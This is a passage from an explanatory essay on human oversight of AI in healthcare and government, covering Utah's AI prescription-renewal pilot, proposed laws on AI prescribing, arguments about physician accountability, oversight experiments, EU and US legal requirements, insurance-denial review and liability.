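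In May, the state published results for the first five months. The table scales the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* to 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 thought this overcautious |

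The state also reported that either a first or a second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The first doctor's figure of 91% is therefore more informative.

Even that figure measures agreement, not whether the renewals were right. The doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss whatever it had failed to ask about. They also worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about how the AI used the information it had, but two doctors can agree about a renewal when neither has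 seen an important blood test.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, though officials thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

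Doctronic had also told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. But those were urgent-care cases, which mostly don't involve deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

### The argument over renewals

Utah's main reason for the pilot is to improve access to care. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and some run out of medicine while they wait. Officials also argue that ordinary renewals are less careful than critics suppose. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply of many drugs without a prescriber's approval.

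The Office acknowledges the weaknesses in this comparison. It has little precise data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and a pharmacist may know the patient. Long-term records also matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. Even so, officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or take a free video appointment, without making either compulsory. A strict requirement would exclude some of the patients who most need easier access.

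The state and the company both cite an estimate that links patients' failure to take prescribed medicine to 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals could help people who would otherwise run out, but not those who forget their pills or stop because of side effects.

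Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme in April. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. John Whyte of the American Medical Association warned that AI prescribing without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash during a renewal. A doctor can examine the rash as well as ask about side effects, which Doctronic's software also does.

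The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the first stage, but it is a weak defence of the later stages, when doctors will no longer review every renewal.

The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. This matters because doctors who no longer approve individual cases can influence them only through the limits placed on the system. When members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticised particular drugs, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state's later slides list one drug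 removed and clearer procedures for others. The Office has since formed a working group with the board.

Those limits can also become looser. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many referrals overcautious. Suppose that for every 1,000 requests, a looser setting approved 60 of the 87 overcautious referrals, along with ten of the 193 that doctors thought appropriate. It would save 70 reviews but let through ten renewals that a doctor should have seen. Whether to accept that tradeoff is a medical decision, even though it looks like a software setting. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original system received.

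Utah has approved three more pilots. One allows another company to renew prescriptions, a second plans pelvic floor exercises, and a third treats mild to moderate acne, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The acne system goes further than Doctronic's, which renews treatments a clinician has already chosen, because it can prescribe a new one. All three are due to start under clinicians' review.

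### Bills that would let AI prescribe

Utah could waive enforcement of its own rules but not federal law. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends partly on federal regulators continuing not to intervene.

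The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would open the way for FDA-approved AI to prescribe drugs. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has written a model bill on autonomous AI providers for states to adopt. Tyroch (2026), a physician, cited both bills in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution asking the American Medical Association to draft legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing.

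The association's delegates took a less absolute position at their 2026 meeting. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they voted to seek laws that would let autonomous tools, including those that prescribe, work only at the direction of the treating physician. A doctor who sets limits for an insulin program could arguably meet that condition, but a Utah patient with no regular doctor would have no treating physician to direct the software.

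### Why the task matters

The three systems differ in how much a mistake can hurt and how soon anyone would notice it.

| | Eye screening | Insulin dosing | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refer now or test again in a year | Adjust the dose of one drug | Continue any of about 190 drugs |
| Result of a mistake | An unnecessary visit or a delayed diagnosis | Blood sugar too high or dangerously low | Anything from a wasted pill to serious bleeding |
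| When it may show | At the specialist's examination or the next test | Often at the next reading | Perhaps only when the patient becomes ill |
| Route to a person | Referral to a specialist | The system tells the patient to seek help | The software, patient or pharmacist can involve a doctor |

Insulin can do serious harm quickly, but each glucose reading helps show whether the last dose was right. A wrongly renewed prescription may produce no warning. For example, a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing can feel well and answer every question honestly while the software keeps renewing a drug that a doctor would have stopped after seeing a blood test.

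Who would pay for a mistake is also less clear in Utah than in eye screening. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, Becker's Hospital Review reports. But its terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the Office proposed that Doctronic remove the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals, and the state's later slides list changes to the terms. Under the agreement, patients keep their legal remedies. However, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI approved, and that doctor may have had no part in the decision.

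Utah also lacks a comparison with ordinary renewals. A trial could randomly assign patients who need a renewal to the AI or their usual route, then compare days without medicine, overdue blood tests and hospital admissions. A cheaper first step would be to have doctors review a mixture of AI and clinic renewals without telling them which is which. Doctors wanted more information in 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended. If they wanted it in 20% of the renewals that clinics approve, the AI would look more careful than the clinics, but if they wanted it in only 2%, the AI would look much less careful.

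## Responsibility, liability and the law

There may be good reasons to keep a practitioner in charge of a decision even if a system would make it more accurately. If one of Utah's automated renewals harms a patient, for example, the patient may want someone to explain what happened, put it right and pay for the damage, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than doctors. But someone can answer for a decision without having made it, and a law that puts a person in charge does not necessarily give that person effective authority.

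### What only a doctor can do

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that doctors must keep responsibility for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They see choosing a treatment as different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Many patients have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that differ from those measured in trials, so a doctor often has good reason to depart from the textbook answer.

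Patients who accept the same predictions can have reason to make different choices. Suppose a blood thinner would lower a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raise the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. A patient who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed should take it, because the 3-point drop in stroke risk counts double, making the benefit 6 and the harm 2. If the patient instead thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke, the benefit is 3 and the harm is 4, so they should refuse it.

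But these values are the patient's, not the doctor's, and a program could ask about them. According to Advisory Board (2026), Emanuel and colleagues' essay in favour of autonomous AI cites a study in which Google's AMIE was "significantly better" than physicians at eliciting complaints and taking a medical history. Taking a history is easier than helping a frightened person work out what matters to them, so the study does not settle whether a program could do the latter. Still, Parsons and Rodman's argument is a stronger case for involving the patient than for involving a doctor.

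They also argue that a doctor who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but a personal stake does not always improve decisions. Judges facing re-election jailed more high-risk defendants just before the vote, but missed court dates and new arrests changed little. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that protects her more than it helps the patient.

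Parsons and Rodman's main claim is that the doctor's lasting role is accountability, which they describe as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. They add that the doctor really owns this risk only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs a queue of recommendations without reading them would not meet that standard.

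Someone must answer for a decision, but this does not mean that a person must make it. The maker of the eye-screening system accepts liability for its diagnoses even though no doctor reads the photographs first. A company can also compensate a patient and correct its software, which the patient's doctor usually cannot do.

A stronger reason for having a human decide is that people may be entitled to put their case to someone who can understand it and change the result. A defendant might accept a harsh decision more readily after a judge has listened to him. But a judge's signature on a finished decision is not enough, because the judge needs time to listen and the power to decide otherwise.

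Delegates at the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 annual meeting adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and call for physicians to oversee any use of it in patient care. The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society have also published a list of five "enduring responsibilities for physicians". Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) reports that the AMA still regards the trust, judgment and ethical conduct of physicians as the foundation of patient care.

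A general demand for oversight does not specify how much each task needs. Programs that choose chemotherapy and programs that send flu vaccination reminders are both part of patient care, but reviewing every reminder would take time that doctors could spend reviewing chemotherapy choices. The delegates' separate position on autonomous tools, which could work at a treating physician's direction, allows for this distinction.

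### Control without approving each case

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to keep people in control of systems that act by themselves. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written mainly with weapons and self-driving cars in mind, they propose two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
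- Tracing: people can trace what the system does back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

An insulin program meets the tracking condition only if it responds to facts, such as vomiting, that would lead a responsible doctor to change the dose. It meets the tracing condition if the doctor who set its limits understands how it works and what it could do to the patient. She can then control the program in this sense even while asleep. The program does not meet the tracing condition if a doctor approves every dose without understanding how it works, even though she is more involved.

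Robodebt failed the tracking condition because its calculation ignored when people had earned their money, which the law made relevant.

The conditions are harder to apply when people disagree about which reasons are relevant. A program that denies expensive insurance claims may respond perfectly to the insurer's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count only relevant moral reasons, so someone has to decide what the insurer owes its members before testing the program. Tracing is also difficult when knowledge is divided, as when only the developer understands a learned model's weaknesses and only the hospital's doctors know the patients.

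### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone in a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

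The Lion Air pilots, who had not known about MCAS, the automated flight-control software, were at risk of being blamed for the crash. Blaming them alone would have left other crews with an aircraft that could still push its nose down because of one faulty sensor.

Operators may also blame themselves. In *Don't blame me*, the drone experiment mentioned earlier, 274 non-experts watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble. In each emergency, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. A simulated AI left some participants with all six actions and restricted others to four, two or one.

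Participants who had only one action available made better decisions than the others and felt less responsible for a crash. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly change accuracy or feelings of responsibility. Until the last round, the AI always left the correct action available, so the experiment does not show what would happen with a system that sometimes removed it.

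In the last round, every action led to a crash, but participants with two or more actions to choose from still felt more responsible than those with only one. Useless alternatives on a screen could also make an operator feel more responsible at work. Participants could reject every action, but those with only one rejected it in just 22 of 700 decisions, probably because doing so would not have saved the drone.

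The public may blame the organisation more than the operator. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to medical harm involving a physician alone and harm involving AI. When AI was involved, participants held the hospital more responsible and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. Their reactions were less negative when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

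This gives hospitals a reason to involve doctors, but not necessarily to give them effective authority. A hospital might reduce complaints just by making the doctor's participation more visible. The participants were also only predicting what they would do, and people who say they would sue often don't.

### Whether responsibility makes doctors more careful

Parsons and Rodman expect doctors to think differently when they have to answer for a decision. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested a related idea in a randomised experiment with licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from Chinese medical licensing questions, half easy and half difficult. After giving a first diagnosis, the physician saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their own if the two diagnoses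 differed.

The study compared four groups of 24 physicians. One group received no special statement about responsibility. The researchers told the second that the physician was fully responsible, and the third that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth had a "dynamic" arrangement, with reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

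| Responsibility arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% | 4 points |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect. Sharing responsibility equally left physicians' confidence much further from their actual performance and may have lowered their accuracy, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

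The groups had done about equally well before they saw the AI's advice. Afterwards, physicians with equal responsibility and those with reminders revised their answers at similar rates, and more often than the others, but only those with reminders did better. They must have been more selective about which advice to accept, a skill physicians need to override an AI usefully.

The reminder may have worked only because it prompted physicians to look again. Testing whether responsibility mattered would require another group that was reminded to check the case without any mention of who was responsible. A reminder that appears when the physician and the AI disagree also can't help when both make the same mistake. The experiment didn't expose anyone to a real complaint or lawsuit. Liu and Wu also warn that physicians might start to ignore the reminders over time.

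Some details of Liu and Wu's paper are reasons for caution. They write that a computer assigned 105 physicians to groups by simple randomisation and that they then excluded nine who failed attention checks. That procedure would produce four groups of exactly 24 only about once in 900 attempts, so the paper may omit something about how they formed the groups. The confidence measure is also unclear. If they calculated the gap between confidence and accuracy case by case, as the paper's definition implies, a result of 4 points would require physicians to be almost certain when they were right and have almost no confidence when they were wrong. They more likely compared each physician's average confidence with average accuracy. They filed their plan before collecting data, but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

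### When oversight rules protect the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency blame whoever was supposed to catch its errors. Green writes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

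Wilson and colleagues apply the same criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". In early work on remotely operated machines, the phrase referred to an actual loop, in which information travelled from sensors to a controller and instructions travelled back to the machine. A person who approves benefit decisions may have no comparable way to correct the system that produces them. Calling this person "in the loop" does not specify what they can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything.

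Green's concern is relevant to a proposal in The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare*, an opinion article about Australia's medical device regulator. The article argues that some AI software should be exempt from device rules if a clinician supervises it according to defined criteria. It compares this arrangement to a Tesla that steers itself while a camera checks that the driver is watching the road.

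Defined criteria for supervision would be better than a vague promise of it, but confirming that people are looking does not show that they can find errors. In the British mammography study, readers with AI looked at the cancers the AI had missed almost as much as readers without it, yet caught far fewer of them. Exempting software from an outside check because clinicians review its output would be dangerous if nobody had tested whether they catch its errors.

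Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. This would move the burden from the individual caseworker to the institution that chose the system.

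The proposal would probably have exposed Robodebt's central error early, because comparing averaged income with a few dozen people's payslips would have revealed it. The proposal is harder to apply to bail or child protection, where the decision often prevents anyone from learning what would otherwise have happened. Tests of oversight could also go out of date when a developer replaces the model or an agency gives its staff more cases.

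Voters with little sympathy for people accused of welfare fraud may approve a system that treats them unfairly. If an agency has to justify only the new system, it may keep a worse human process. In Angelova and colleagues' study, 90% of judges did worse than the bail algorithm, so waiting for perfect evidence about oversight could also do harm. Green's plan covers government agencies, so private hospitals and insurers would need another body to review their systems.

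### What the law requires

Several laws already require human involvement or treat it as a reason for lighter regulation.

| Law | When it applies | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Limits significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively |
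| US medical device law | Since 2016; guidance revised in January 2026 | Exempts some software if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice |
| California's SB 1120 | Since January 2025 | Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Since July 2026 | A medical director must review insurance denials based on medical necessity |

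Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

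The word "solely" means an organisation could get around the rule by asking an employee to approve every output and claiming that a person had made the decision. Wilson and colleagues think most AI systems probably fall outside Article 22 because a person takes some part in the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent token approval with guidance that requires meaningful involvement from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

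In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The court did not set a percentage of scores that a bank must follow to count as drawing strongly on them. A caseworker who follows nearly every score may be deferring to the scores or may agree with them for good reasons.

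The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring effective authority. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those organisations must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

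These duties cover causal power and much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, but they do not set a minimum time for each case. A breast radiologist with 100 patients a day could have good training and a working override button but no time to investigate an unexplained mark. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since the doctors trained in AI in the trial described in AI-Rx still followed planted errors.

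The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as deciding who qualifies for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Under US law, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria for exemption.

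MYCIN would have met the independent-review condition more easily than a language model because a doctor could inspect its rules. The exemption also depends on what the software lets clinicians review, and it doesn't require proof that busy clinicians do so. Cognizant gives the example of a widely used sepsis model from the company Epic, which hospitals deployed as decision support without FDA clearance. In an outside test, the model missed sepsis in 67% of the patients who had it.

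### Signatures on insurance denials

In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article written for the software company CureIS Healthcare, Knight reports that American insurers process more than five billion payment claims a year. At a large insurer, software may generate thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers examine the most complex, glance at the others and approve a batch, while the system records a name and a time. Knight compares some of these signatures to those of an autopen, a machine that signs documents.

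California's SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional who decides must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175 requires the medical director to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

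Both laws therefore require more than a signature, but a regulator would struggle to tell whether the reviewer had complied. Suppose five doctors each work eight hours and together review 1,000 proposed denials a day. Each has 2.4 minutes per case, including time to open the record. That may be enough for a duplicate request but not for a patient with a rare cancer. Neither law sets a minimum review time, and the records of both reviews might look the same.

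The laws apply mainly to denials, so an insurer can still use software to approve care quickly. This makes sense if a wrongful denial does more harm than an unnecessary approval. It also gives the doctors more time to review proposed denials, unless the insurer then employs fewer doctors.

Better records could show whether the review was real. Knight says most insurers can prove that someone looked at a claim, but few can reproduce the exact data, rules and recommendation the reviewer saw. Her company has an interest in selling systems that keep such records, but her point is sound, because an investigator can't tell whether a doctor overlooked an important test result without knowing whether it was on the screen. The AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind denials, and to audit their AI tools after significant changes.

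### Who pays for a mistake

Laws about oversight often leave open who must compensate someone harmed by a decision. In a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive the same year.

Uncertainty can discourage good overrides. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is wrong, and she expects one unit of blame for following bad advice and three for overriding good advice. Her expected blame is 0.6 if she follows the system and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrides it. If she wants to protect herself, she will follow advice that she believes is probably wrong. If the penalties were reversed, she might reject good advice just as readily.

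The Becker's article proposes dividing responsibility among three parties. Developers would answer for the system's design, training data and performance claims. Hospitals would answer for testing it locally, fitting it into clinical work and training staff. Clinicians would answer for using it appropriately, checking its output in proportion to the risk and recording when they relied on it or overrode it.

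This division partly matches what each party can control, since a radiologist cannot retrain a faulty model. But the article also recommends that the clinician remain the final decision-maker for every diagnosis and treatment. If courts treat that as accepting full responsibility, she could still be held liable for a fault that only the developer or hospital could have found.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will cover products put on the market from 9 December 2026, strengthens claims against manufacturers. It explicitly includes software, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but generally still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Proving a defect may be difficult after a single wrong diagnosis, because even a well-made system will sometimes be wrong.

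### Oversight after launch

Practitioners cannot correct a repeated fault through their authority over individual cases alone. Someone also has to collect their reports, look for a pattern and decide whether to change or stop the system. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, writes that nearly all of the 12 clinical AI studies in a review had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch.

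Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't easily check the claim. The headline also overstates the finding, because hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not report. The sample is also small. Even if 22% of all such studies reported a formal mechanism, a random sample of 12 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

Other evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating decision support systems that learn from data, and found that none suggested involving practitioners in monitoring a system after it reached the market. These frameworks were guidelines, so they show what hospitals and developers were advised to do, not what they did.

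*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national American sample in which 58.1% of hospitals carried out some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for declining performance. Such monitoring may not involve the practitioners who use the system, so a technical team could track accuracy without learning that doctors had stopped reading the alerts.

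*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* is a retrospective study of two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. At launch, preparations for procurement and data handling were more complete than those for staff training, local testing or monitoring. The rules for when to stop using the system were also incomplete, and it was unclear whom clinicians should contact when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers did not formally test whether different assessors would score the deployments the same way, though a missing contact is easy to recognise. A clinician at one of these sites could reject a wrong answer for her own patient but have no clear way to stop the system from giving a colleague the same answer.
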